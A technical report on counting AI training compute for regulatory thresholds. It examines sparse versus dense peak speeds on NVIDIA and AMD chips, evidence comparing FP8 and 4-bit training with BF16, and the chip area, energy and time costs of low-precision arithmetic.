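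An ordinary chip would also get 40 from the weights 8, 0, 0 and 6, so skipping the zeros adds no error. The change from 38 to 40 comes from pruning. To make up for it, Mishra and colleagues retrain the pruned model on the original schedule, keeping the zeros in place.

The method also saves memory. Four 16-bit weights take up 64 bits, while two weights and their indices take up 36 bits, a saving of about 44%. With 8-bit weights, the saving is about 38% because the indices stay the same size.

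*Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) explains that the chip skips zeros only if programmers first compress the matrix and then use a special sparse instruction. With the ordinary instruction, multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number.

### The case for each convention

Chip makers count the skipped operations because the user gets the same matrix product as from a dense calculation on the pruned weights, in as little as half the time. The A100 can perform 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its sparse peak is 624 trillion, the rate that a chip that skipped no multiplications would need to finish the same work in the same time as an A100 that skips half of them.

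HPL-MxP similarly counts the equivalent 64-bit work when rating supercomputers, but it requires the answer to be as accurate as a 64-bit solver's. Sparse peaks are quoted without such a check, on the assumption that the user has pruned the model and is satisfied with the result.

The dense peak is the better rating for a chip whose future use is unknown, because it applies to any matrix, pruned or not. It therefore suits export rules, since regulators cannot know which models a buyer will run. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* also favors the dense figure, arguing that it reflects the number of multiply-accumulate units on the chip. Qualcomm usually quotes dense speeds for its own processors, so it would benefit if rivals' sparse figures were halved to give dense ones.

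Erben and colleagues are concerned with the total number of operations in a training run. They exclude anything that does not contribute to the model, and skipped multiplications contribute nothing to it. Counting only non-zero values also fits their advice to count the operations that the hardware actually performs.

The two principles can still conflict. If more than two weights in a group are zero, the compressed format still stores one or two of the zeros, and the chip multiplies by them. Rounding to 4 bits creates many more zeros from small weights, and the ordinary instruction does not skip them. Counting only operations on non-zero weights would leave out all of these multiplications, although the chip performed them. The count would then depend on the number format, which Erben and colleagues say it should not. It would be more consistent to exclude only the operations that the chip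 skips.

### Substituting the matching peak

For estimates based on chip time, Erben and colleagues write that fine-grained sparsity "needs to substitute the according peak FLOP performance", but they don't say which peak that is. Elsewhere they tell developers to take peak speeds from the chip maker's data sheet. The figure listed there for sparse matrices is the sparse peak, which counts the skipped multiplications that their own rule excludes.

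Suppose a developer uses H100s for 100,000 chip-hours of 16-bit training and, for simplicity, runs every multiplication with the sparse instruction. The chips average 396 trillion operations per second on non-zero values, which is equivalent to about 792 trillion dense operations per second. The total depends on the peak and on how the developer measures utilisation:

| Peak, trillion operations per second | Utilisation | Total operations |
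|---|---|---|
| 989 (dense) | 40% | 1.42 × 10^23 |
| 1,979 (sparse) | 40% | 2.85 × 10^23 |
| 1,979 (sparse) | 20% | 1.42 × 10^23 |
| 989 (dense) | 20% | 7.1 × 10^22 |

Only 1.42 × 10^23 is right under the non-zero rule. The second row counts every skipped multiplication. The third corrects for this by adjusting utilisation "to reflect actual compute usage", as Erben and colleagues suggest in an annex. The last row excludes the skipped operations twice, because it halves both the peak and the utilisation. Its total is the only one below the Commission's criterion of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model.

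Comparison with a second estimate based on parameters would reveal the error, but Erben and colleagues recommend reporting the harmonic mean of the two. Combining 2.85 × 10^23 with the correct 1.42 × 10^23 gives 1.9 × 10^23, which is still a third too high. It would be simpler to define the peak as the highest rate of operations on the values that the chip actually multiplies. With exact 2:4 sparsity, this rate is half the sparse peak.

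### Pruned weights in the backward pass

When estimating compute from parameter counts, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If half the weights are pruned, the estimate falls from 6 × P × D to 3 × P × D, where P still includes the pruned weights. A real training run would probably not save that much compute.

NVIDIA's hardware needs two zeros in every four weights along the dimension it sums over. The forward pass satisfies this, so its 2 × P × D operations fall to P × D. To compute gradients for a layer's inputs, the chip transposes the weight matrix and sums over the other dimension, where the zeros need not follow the pattern. To compute gradients for the weights, it multiplies inputs by gradients, neither of which has been pruned. Each gradient step still takes 2 × P × D operations unless the developer arranges further sparsity, so the chip performs 5 × P × D in total.

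A run that would nominally take 10^24 operations could therefore count as 10^24, 8.3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^23. The middle figure is the number of operations the chip performs, and the lowest comes from Erben and colleagues' formula. Mishra and colleagues train the model without pruning before they train it again, and that first round adds 6 × P × D operations under any of these counts. They accepted the extra training because they wanted to speed up the finished model.

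### Mixture-of-experts models

Sparsity can also mean that a model leaves whole blocks of parameters unused for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The other experts do not process that token, though they may process the next one. Pruning under the 2:4 pattern instead sets individual weights to zero, and these are the same for every token.

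Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 100 billion parameters, uses 20 billion of them for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Counting only those active parameters gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations, while counting all 100 billion gives 6 × 10^24, most of which the chips never performed.

Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based estimate needs no special adjustment here. The chip receives only the multiplications for the chosen experts, and those use ordinary dense matrices, so the dense peak is the right one to use. If a developer also pruned each expert to the 2:4 pattern, both kinds of sparsity would reduce the count.

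The way analysts count operations in mixture-of-experts models is another argument against counting skipped zeros in a training run. They leave out the operations that unused experts would have required, so it would be inconsistent to include the operations that a pruned model's missing weights would have required.

### The Commission's worked examples

The training-compute annex to the European Commission's guidelines has no rule on structured sparsity. Its instruction to count all operations equally does not settle whether a skipped multiplication is an operation. But the annex describes the architecture-based method as an estimate of the operations "performed", and its general rule is that developers should count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Both are reasons to leave skipped multiplications out.

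The Commission's worked examples in the annex use dense speeds, 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 300 trillion for the A100, which is close to that chip's dense 16-bit peak. The Commission doesn't explain either choice, and the guidelines specify only "peak theoretical performance". A developer who took the sparse 16-bit figure from the H100 data sheet would double the total in the Commission's example, a difference far larger than the 30% error margin.

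The annex limits the formula 6 × P × D to some dense language models. "Dense" probably distinguishes them from mixture-of-experts models, because the formula uses the total number of parameters. The annex gives no such formula for models with pruned weights, so their developers would have to estimate the operations in each pass directly.

### From the A100 to Blackwell

NVIDIA labelled its first sparse speeds clearly. In its launch post for the A100, NVIDIA (2020) printed the dense and sparse figures side by side, with a footnote calling the sparse ones "effective" speeds. The data sheet (NVIDIA, 2020) also paired them, for example 156 and 312 teraFLOPS for TF32. *The A100 Datacenter GPU and Ampere Architecture* gives an "effective peak" of 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the dense rate.

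The launch post also compared the A100's sparse speeds with those of the older V100, which could not skip zeros. It described the A100 as 20 times as fast on FP32 data "with sparsity", or 10 times without. Even the 10-times figure compares different formats, because the V100 multiplied the numbers in FP32 and the A100 shortened them to TF32.

NVIDIA's H100 data sheet no longer listed dense speeds, so readers had to halve the sparse ones. Halving gives the wrong dense 4-bit speed for the B300 because, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA raised the dense speed by 50% over the previous version and left the sparse speed unchanged. SemiAnalysis also reports that AMD dropped structured sparsity for the MXFP8, MXFP6 and MXFP4 formats on its MI355X to save chip area. Halving AMD's figures for those formats would therefore give half the true dense speed.

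### Rubin's adaptive compression

The label on the compute figure for NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, has changed since the chip was announced. An early report by SemiAnalysis gave Rubin 50 petaFLOPS of "dense" 4-bit compute, or 50,000 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's launch post, *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, listed 50 petaFLOPS for inference (running a finished model) and 35 for training. It attributed the higher figure to "adaptive compression" and footnoted it only as "Transformer Engine compute".

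NVIDIA now labels the 50 petaFLOPS figure a "sparse specification" and the 35 petaFLOPS figure a "dense specification" on its product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a system with 72 of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* also calls the higher figure sparse. Taking 50 petaFLOPS as the dense speed would overstate it by 43%.

The table shows how the relationship between the dense and sparse peaks has changed. The B300 row starts from the B200's rounded dense speed and assumes that the B200's sparse speed is twice as high. The last column is half the sparse peak, which is the rate at which the chip performs operations if it skips exactly half of them.

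| Chip and format | Dense peak | Sparse peak | Ratio | Performed at sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 624 | 2 | 312 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 2 | 989 |
| B300, 4-bit | 13,500 | 18,000 | 1.33 | 9,000 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 50,000 | 1.43 | 25,000 |

*All speeds are in trillions of operations per second.*

On the A100 and H100, the dense peak equals the top rate of operations on non-zero values in sparse work. On the B300 and Rubin, the dense peak is higher than that rate, so a hardware-based estimate that uses the dense peak could overstate the operations in sparse work, unless the developer measured utilisation against the same peak. The US export rule would still use the dense peak, which gives Rubin a TPP of 140,000 at 4 bits, compared with 200,000 using the sparse peak.

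Rubin may also need a different definition of a skipped value. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports that NVIDIA described the method at the 2026 Hot Chips conference as a more general 2:4 format that skips values near zero. NVIDIA claimed that most models need no changes or fine-tuning to use it. SemiAnalysis describes the chip as finding sparsity as data passes through, whereas on the A100 the programmer must prune and compress the weights beforehand.

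Skipping a small nonzero value changes the answer slightly. Under a literal reading of Erben and colleagues' rule, the skipped multiplication would still count because the parameter was not zero. The distinction between dense and sparse matrices also becomes less clear, since a user could supply an ordinary matrix and let the chip discard part of it. NVIDIA's own label resolves this for Rubin, but another maker could describe the same kind of speed as dense.

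## Whether 8-bit and 4-bit training matches 16-bit training

Counting a low-precision operation the same as a 16-bit one assumes that it contributes nearly as much to a model. The scaling laws used to test this assumption come from small training runs. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters mostly in 8 or 4 bits, and a few have compared the results with training in higher precision.

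### DeepSeek-V3

The first widely documented large training run in FP8 produced DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that no open-source large model before DeepSeek-V3 had used FP8 in training.

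DeepSeek used FP8 for the matrix multiplications in the linear layers, in both the forward and backward passes. It kept attention, normalisation, the router, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the output layer in BF16 or FP32. It also kept the master copy of the weights, which training updates, in FP32.

DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale to limit the damage from unusually large values. It also found that the tensor cores in its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total when multiplying FP8 numbers, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. To reduce these errors, its program moved the partial total into FP32 after every 128 products.

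DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two test models, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model trained on about 0.9 trillion. The loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. DeepSeek did not report training a BF16 version of V3 itself, which trained on about 16 times as many tokens as the larger test model.

DeepSeek described a gap of 0.25% as well within the randomness of training. But Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026) later trained each of two models three times with the same 4-bit method, and each model's final losses differed by at most about 0.06%. If DeepSeek's runs were as repeatable, a gap close to 0.25% would be real, though still small.

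The result also depends on details of the method. When DeepSeek used one scale per 128 × 128 block for the gradients of the activations, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that its loss rose instead of falling. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek's elaborate method suggests earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. It calls for rigorous tests of whether new methods match BF16 or work only with familiar model designs and settings.

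*Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget project that used consumer graphics chips, compared FP8 and BF16 training at five model sizes, with 20 training tokens per parameter. FP8 raised the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) by 0.0031 to 0.0039, or about 0.1% if the loss was around 3.

### NVIDIA's 4-bit training run

NVIDIA's main test of NVFP4 trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares this run with an FP8 run of the same model, not a BF16 one. The 4-bit model's validation loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for the first 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA then gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5%.

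The run needed several techniques beyond the format's block scales. NVIDIA used BF16 for the linear layers in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks. In smaller tests, training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits, and the last layers were the most sensitive to the lower precision.

NVIDIA also rounded the gradients stochastically. A value of 2.25 lies between 2 and 3 in FP4, so it becomes 2 three-quarters of the time and 3 the rest, which gives 2.25 on average. Ordinary rounding would give 2 every time. But stochastic rounding increases the average size of the errors, and using it for weights or activations made a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge.

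Another technique, the random Hadamard transform, spreads out large values before rounding. For example, if we ignore the random sign changes, a transform of four values turns 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, which halves the largest value. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged. NVIDIA used the transform on groups of 16 values, and only when computing weight gradients.

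Finally, NVIDIA gave each 16 × 16 block of weights a single scale. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so if scales ran only along rows, the forward and backward passes would group the weights differently and round them to different values. Square blocks let both passes use the same rounded weights. The loss got worse when NVIDIA removed any one of these techniques or kept fewer layers in BF16.

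Switching to BF16 late in training can close most of the gap in loss that rounding causes. In a separate test, NVIDIA switched the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, and its loss reached the FP8 model's. Switching only the forward pass put about 6% of the run's total computation in BF16 and reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, so most of the gap came from rounding in that pass.

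### What a loss gap costs in training data

NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4. Loss falls so slowly late in training that closing even a small gap can take a lot of data. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one.

So an MXFP4 operation was worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation in this test. Bit-length weighting would count the two equally because both multiply 4-bit numbers.

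Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, later improved the method. Their changes included a more accurate way to keep gradients correct on average and a choice between two scales for each block. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter design and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The final gap with BF16 fell to just under 1.2% for the first model and 0.81% for the second.

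The table converts these gaps into training data on the assumption that each percentage point of loss corresponds to 36% more tokens, as in NVIDIA's comparison of the two 4-bit formats.

| Comparison with BF16 | Loss gap | BF16 tokens needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's FP8 tests | under 0.25% | over 93% |
| NVFP4, 30 billion parameters, 2026 method | under 0.81% | over 78% |
| NVFP4, 8 billion parameters, 2026 method | under 1.2% | over 69% |
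| NVFP4, 8 billion parameters, 2025 method | about 1.5% | about 63% |

8-bit training appears to waste at most a few per cent of the compute, and 4-bit training roughly a fifth to a third. These figures are rough because the exchange rate depends on the model and on how far training has gone. Even the lowest exchange rate for 4-bit training is well above the 0.25 that bit-length weighting gives a 4-bit operation.

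Results from AMD imply a similar exchange rate. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model until it reached a set loss. With techniques like NVIDIA's, the MXFP4 run needed 20% more steps than the BF16 run. That fell to 5% when they stopped weights from flipping repeatedly between neighbouring 4-bit values. Each percentage point of loss gap corresponded to 57% more steps in the first case and 27% in the second.

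AMD's test was very short, however. The model reached the target after only about 2.1 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues checked the loss every 768 steps, so the smallest difference they could detect was one interval, which equals the 5% difference. They also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on chips that don't support it. Three other techniques reduced the rounding error in individual multiplications but did not improve the trained model, so the accuracy of individual operations is a poor guide to their value in training.

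### Larger 4-bit models in 2026

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to train much larger, publicly released models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. These runs show that 4-bit training can produce competitive models at this scale, but NVIDIA did not report complete BF16 versions for comparison.

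For Ultra, NVIDIA instead copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The table shows how much higher the loss was in the 4-bit run than in the BF16 copies.

| Copied after | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
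| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

These gaps probably understate the gap to a full BF16 run, though NVIDIA treats them as a proxy for it. Each BF16 copy had only 74 billion tokens to recover from training on trillions in 4 bits, and the first two gaps were wider at the end than at the start. The 0.03% gap doesn't show that 4-bit training worked, because both the 4-bit run and its BF16 copy were diverging by then. None of the copies covered the final lowering of the learning rate, when the gap widened in NVIDIA's smaller models.

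Ultra's training diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, a change it had made to speed up communication between chips. Small contributions were lost to rounding, and returning to FP32 fixed the problem. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, which is some evidence that 4-bit arithmetic was not the cause, although earlier 4-bit training could have left the model unstable. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate sooner and shortened the run.

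By the end of Super's training, the gradients were exactly zero for 7% of its parameters. In a smaller model, NVIDIA found about three times as many zero gradients in NVFP4 as in BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, because 4-bit rounding turned many gradients that were tiny in BF16 into zeros. The BF16 model reached a similar number of zeros only after about 10 trillion tokens. A zero gradient adds nothing to a weight's update at that step, but NVIDIA did not show how much this harmed the finished model.

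### The mixture of formats

*Puro-2B* describes training in FP8, but FP8 accounted for only 72% of the computation. For a run of 10^24 operations with the same mixture, the rival rules give:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Equal counting | 10^24 |
| Bit-length weighting, applied to each operation | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Bit-length weighting, treating the whole run as 8-bit | 5 × 10^23 |
| Only operations at 16 bits or above | 2.8 × 10^23 |

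The table treats all the remaining operations as 16-bit. Relying on the label alone would understate the weighted total by more than a fifth.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA list formats by type of layer, so outsiders have to estimate the share of operations in each format from layer sizes. In Super, NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network in BF16, along with the layers that feed into and out of attention. It used MXFP8 for one type of layer in which NVFP4 had rounded too many values to zero, so the run combined 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications.

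Formats can also change during a run. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16 until the total reached 6 trillion. Even if every operation in the first stage had been 4-bit, 4-bit operations would have made up only about 76% of the total. The switch came just as the learning rate began to fall, which is when NVIDIA recommends switching.

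### Model size and training length

The published gaps do not grow consistently with model size. In *Puro-2B*, they barely changed across the five sizes, and Agrusa and colleagues found a smaller gap in their 30-billion-parameter model than in their 8-billion-parameter one. These two models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not show that larger models tolerate rounding better.

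Larger models seem to need more careful methods. In NVIDIA's tests, randomly changing signs in the Hadamard transform made no noticeable difference at 1.2 billion parameters but improved the loss at 12 billion. Group size also mattered only in the larger model.

Training length has a clearer effect. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers used NVFP4, but remained stable for the full trillion tokens when the last 15% of the network used BF16. The ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and methods that ended up weaker often looked better at first. Short tests can catch methods that fail quickly, but a method that passes may still fail later in training.

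NVIDIA kept the sensitive layers in BF16 when it trained a 12-billion-parameter model on more than 800 tokens per parameter. The gap stayed below 1% until the learning rate fell, rather than widening steadily. This is evidence against a penalty that keeps growing with data, as in Sun and colleagues' scaling law, at least when the gradients are correct on average.

*Dory1.0-4B* is a partial exception to the rule of keeping sensitive layers in higher precision, since it also used NVFP4 in the first and last layers of its main stack. The model normalises its internal vectors, which may limit the large values that cause problems in 4-bit training.

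### Benchmark scores

A small gap in loss could still hide a larger setback on particular tasks. NVIDIA tested its 12-billion-parameter models on a range of benchmarks:

| Tasks | FP8 score | NVFP4 score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Coding | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Coding is the only category with a substantial drop. NVIDIA suspects noise, because the score on one of the two coding tests fell at the last checkpoint. This is plausible, since the drop in NVIDIA's table is 4.8%, and coding scores varied by around 6% between Agrusa and colleagues' repeated runs of the same method. Their 8-billion-parameter models' scores varied by almost 10% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. NVIDIA's two models scored 62.62 and 62.58 on that test, and such a close match must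 be partly luck.

Benchmarks this noisy also cannot rule out a real drop in performance of a few per cent. NVIDIA ran the evaluations in BF16, which removes the forward-pass rounding that caused most of the loss gap. The 4-bit model may therefore have scored better than it would have with 4-bit arithmetic. Evaluating in BF16 is still a fair test of what the weights learned, which is what matters for counting training compute.

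For Super, NVIDIA tried switching to MXFP8 shortly before lowering the learning rate. The loss improved, but none of the benchmark scores improved consistently, so NVIDIA kept NVFP4 for the whole run. Small differences in loss may not affect these tasks, or the benchmarks may be too imprecise to show it.

There is less evidence about models after further training for reasoning. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in NVFP4, with answers generated in FP8, came within 2% of a BF16 baseline. Reinforcement learning was a much shorter stage than pretraining, so this result does not show whether models pretrained in 4 bits and 16 bits would reason equally well after the same further training.

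### Makers' own comparisons

NVIDIA and AMD use low-precision speed as a selling point for their chips, so they benefit from results that favour it. NVIDIA also used an FP8 baseline for its longest comparison, which makes the 4-bit run look slightly better. If the FP8 model was 0.25% behind BF16, the 4-bit run's gap to BF16 would be about 1.75%.

But NVIDIA has published its divergences, the zero gradients and the layers that do not work in 4 bits, which a company interested only in promotion would have left out. Agrusa and colleagues, who include researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, found a gap of about 1.4% for the 2025 method, close to NVIDIA's own 1.5%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* found gaps of the same order in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, and its method reduced the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%.

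OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other makers of leading closed models generally do not publish which number formats they train in, what share of operations uses each format, or any runs comparing formats. They have a strong incentive to avoid formats that noticeably harm a very expensive model. But they could accept a somewhat worse result per operation if low precision let them do many more operations for the same money, and outsiders could not tell this from the finished model.

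## What low-precision operations cost in chip area, energy and time

Developers accept the small losses of 8-bit and 4-bit training because it uses fewer resources. Bit-length weighting, the principle behind TPP, implies that an 8-bit operation takes half the resources of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation takes a quarter. These ratios are about right for the number of bits a chip has to move, but they overstate the size of the multiplier a short format needs and greatly understate the time low-precision training takes.

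### Multiplying, moving and adding

In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two 4-digit numbers need 16 small products and two 8-digit numbers need 64. A hardware multiplier does the same with binary digits, so its area and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of digits.

In a floating-point format, only the mantissas go through this process, since the chip adds the exponents. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019), a post about Google's TPU chips, describes BF16 multipliers as about half the size of FP16 ones and an eighth the size of FP32 ones. The chip reference site WikiChip gets similar ratios by squaring the mantissa lengths, including the leading 1. The table extends that calculation to shorter formats.

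| Format | Mantissa digits | Square | Multiplier size, BF16 = 1 | Bit length, BF16 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 9 | 2 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 1.9 | 1 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| INT8 | 8 | 64 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

INT8 needs as large a multiplier as BF16 despite having half the bits, because it has no exponent and all eight bits go into the multiplication. FP8 needs a multiplier a quarter of that size.

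Moving numbers is simpler, because the wires and memory they need are proportional to their bit length. An NVFP4 number needs 28% as much of both as a 16-bit number, including its share of the block's scale.

Lower precision barely reduces the area and energy that addition needs, because the running total stays in a long format. Addition is also a surprisingly large part of the work. To add two floating-point numbers, a chip has to shift one of them until their exponents match, and it may have to shift the result again. *The Missing 2x*, a blog post on chip design by michalpitr, puts the multiplier in a BF16 unit at about 680 gates and the two shifters at 760. *MIAO* (Wong, Rakela and colleagues, 2026) presents circuits designed at Berkeley for the MX formats. In its baseline designs, accumulation took more than half the area of each processing element (the small circuit that multiplies two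 numbers and adds the product to a total) and up to 54% of the element's energy.

Suppose the multiplication and the addition each use half the energy of a BF16 multiply-accumulate. Switching to E4M3 cuts the multiplication's energy to a quarter and leaves the addition's energy unchanged, so the total falls to 62.5% of the BF16 level. Switching to FP4 lowers it only to 53%. Both totals are higher than the 50% and 25% that bit-length weighting would give, even though the multiplier shrinks much faster than the bit length.

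### Published energy estimates

*INT v.s. FP* gives estimates from a gate-level model, which adds up the logic gates in each design using a library for TSMC's FinFET processes. The figures in *INT v.s. FP* (2025) are relative to MXFP8 at the same number of operations per second:

| Format | Energy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 1 | 1 |
| MXINT8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| NVFP4 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| NVINT4 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

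Going from 8-bit to 4-bit floating point nearly halves the energy, which is close to what bit-length weighting predicts. The square law alone predicts a drop to a quarter. However, the two 8-bit formats differ in energy by more than a third, which no weight based on bit length can capture. The model also leaves out wiring, registers and the circuits that convert numbers to the short format.

Wong and colleagues estimated the energy per operation of a whole accelerator, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for a 16-nanometre process. Their designs use square grids of processing elements and store running totals in fewer bits where this does little harm.

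| Format | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid | 32 × 32 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 6.39 | 4.19 | 3.65 |
| MXFP6 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| MXFP4 | 1.45 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The big drop in energy per operation between 8 and 6 bits comes mainly from a higher operation rate, not from smaller multipliers. Dividing the reported power by the energy per operation shows that the 6-bit and 4-bit designs ran four times as many operations per second as the 8-bit ones, for roughly the same power. From 6 bits to 4, where the rate stays the same, the energy in the middle column falls by 19%, whereas it would fall by a third if it were proportional to bit length. An MXFP8 operation also takes 75% more energy on the smallest grid than on the largest.

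Using running totals shorter than BF16 saved 24% to 36% of the energy per operation, and Wong and colleagues found that it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 1.6%. Two chips that multiply the same inputs could therefore differ by a third in energy and still have the same TPP, which doesn't depend on the length of the running total.

Estimates for FP8 and INT8 disagree for much the same reason. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that FP8 needs 53% more gates than INT8, or 183% more if the running total is kept in FP32. *Integer or Floating Point?* (2023) finds almost no difference in area between complete FP8 and INT8 units in TSMC's 7-nanometre process. At 4 bits, however, *LLM-FP4* (2023) reports that an INT4 multiplier takes twice the area of an FP4 multiplier in a 40-nanometre process.

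None of this changes a whole chip's size much. *Learning from Students* (2024) assumes that multiply-accumulate units take up 10% of a chip and memory 60%. On those assumptions, a change to the number format that made the units 27.9% larger made the whole chip only 3.6% larger.

### Bit operations

Researchers who design low-precision networks often use a steeper weight than bit length, called bit operations. *Search What You Want* (2020) gives the simplest form:

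bit operations = operations × bits per weight × bits per activation

A 16-bit operation counts as 256 bit operations, an 8-bit one as 64 and a 4-bit one as 16. A fuller version, which *Ps and Qs* (2021) adapts from Baskin and colleagues, counts the addition separately. For each multiply-accumulate in a dense layer it gives:

b_w × b_a + b_w + b_a + log2(n)

Here b_w and b_a are the bit lengths of the weight and the activation, and n is the number of products in each sum. The last term accounts for the extra bits the sum needs as it grows. When n is 4,096, a multiply-accumulate comes to 300 at 16 bits, 92 at 8 bits and 36 at 4 bits.

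| Bit length of both inputs | TPP weight | Bit operations, simple | Bit operations, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Counting bit operations is also more sensible than using TPP when the inputs have different bit widths. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit activation takes 64 bit operations, the same as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, whereas TPP would count it as a 16-bit operation.

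According to *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023), bit operations accurately predict an accelerator's area and hence its power use. That paper concerns circuits built for one network, where the designer can give every multiplier exactly the bits it needs, but a GPU's multipliers are fixed when the chip is made. *Differentiable Joint Pruning and Quantization for Hardware Efficiency* (2020) states that the measure assumes computation "can be done optimally in an ideal world". The measure also uses the full bit length, so it gives INT8 and FP8 the same weight although their multipliers differ fourfold.

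If regulators had built TPP on bit operations, a chip's shortest formats would rarely have determined its rating. At its rounded peak speeds, the B200 would score 576,000 at 16 bits, 288,000 at 8 bits and 144,000 at 4 bits.

### Why the peak only doubles

A chip that took full advantage of the square law would run FP8 at four times its BF16 speed. Chips fall short of this partly because the same wires carry only twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. To use the wires fully for INT8, michalpitr gave each processing element a second multiplier and a three-way adder. This increased the gate count by a little over 20% and doubled the INT8 rate. A larger speedup would have required more wires.

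INT8 runs no faster than BF16 without the second multiplier. Google's TPUv4i peaks at 138 trillion operations per second in both formats (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*). The paper compares it with NVIDIA's T4, which goes from 65 trillion in FP16 to 130 trillion in INT8. So the usual doubling, which bit-length weighting relies on, reflects how much data a chip can feed to its multipliers and is a poor guide to the chip area, energy or time each multiplication takes.

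### Training speed on the B200

Peak rates are a poor guide to how long a training run takes. In a post on low-precision training, NVIDIA reports the speed of its B200 chips when training 8-billion-parameter models. The figures count every operation as one, whatever its precision, so the ratios between them are the speed-ups. The dense peaks are rounded, and all speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

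| Format | Measured speed | Speed-up | Dense peak | Utilisation | Time per operation, BF16 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1 | 2,250 | 52% | 1 |
| FP8, one scale per array | 1,547 | 1.33 | 4,500 | 34% | 0.75 |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32 | 4,500 | 34% | 0.76 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 9,000 | 21% | 0.63 |

The 4-bit peak is four times the BF16 peak, but training ran only 1.59 times as fast. An NVFP4 operation took 63% as long as a BF16 operation, far more than the 25% expected from its bit length.

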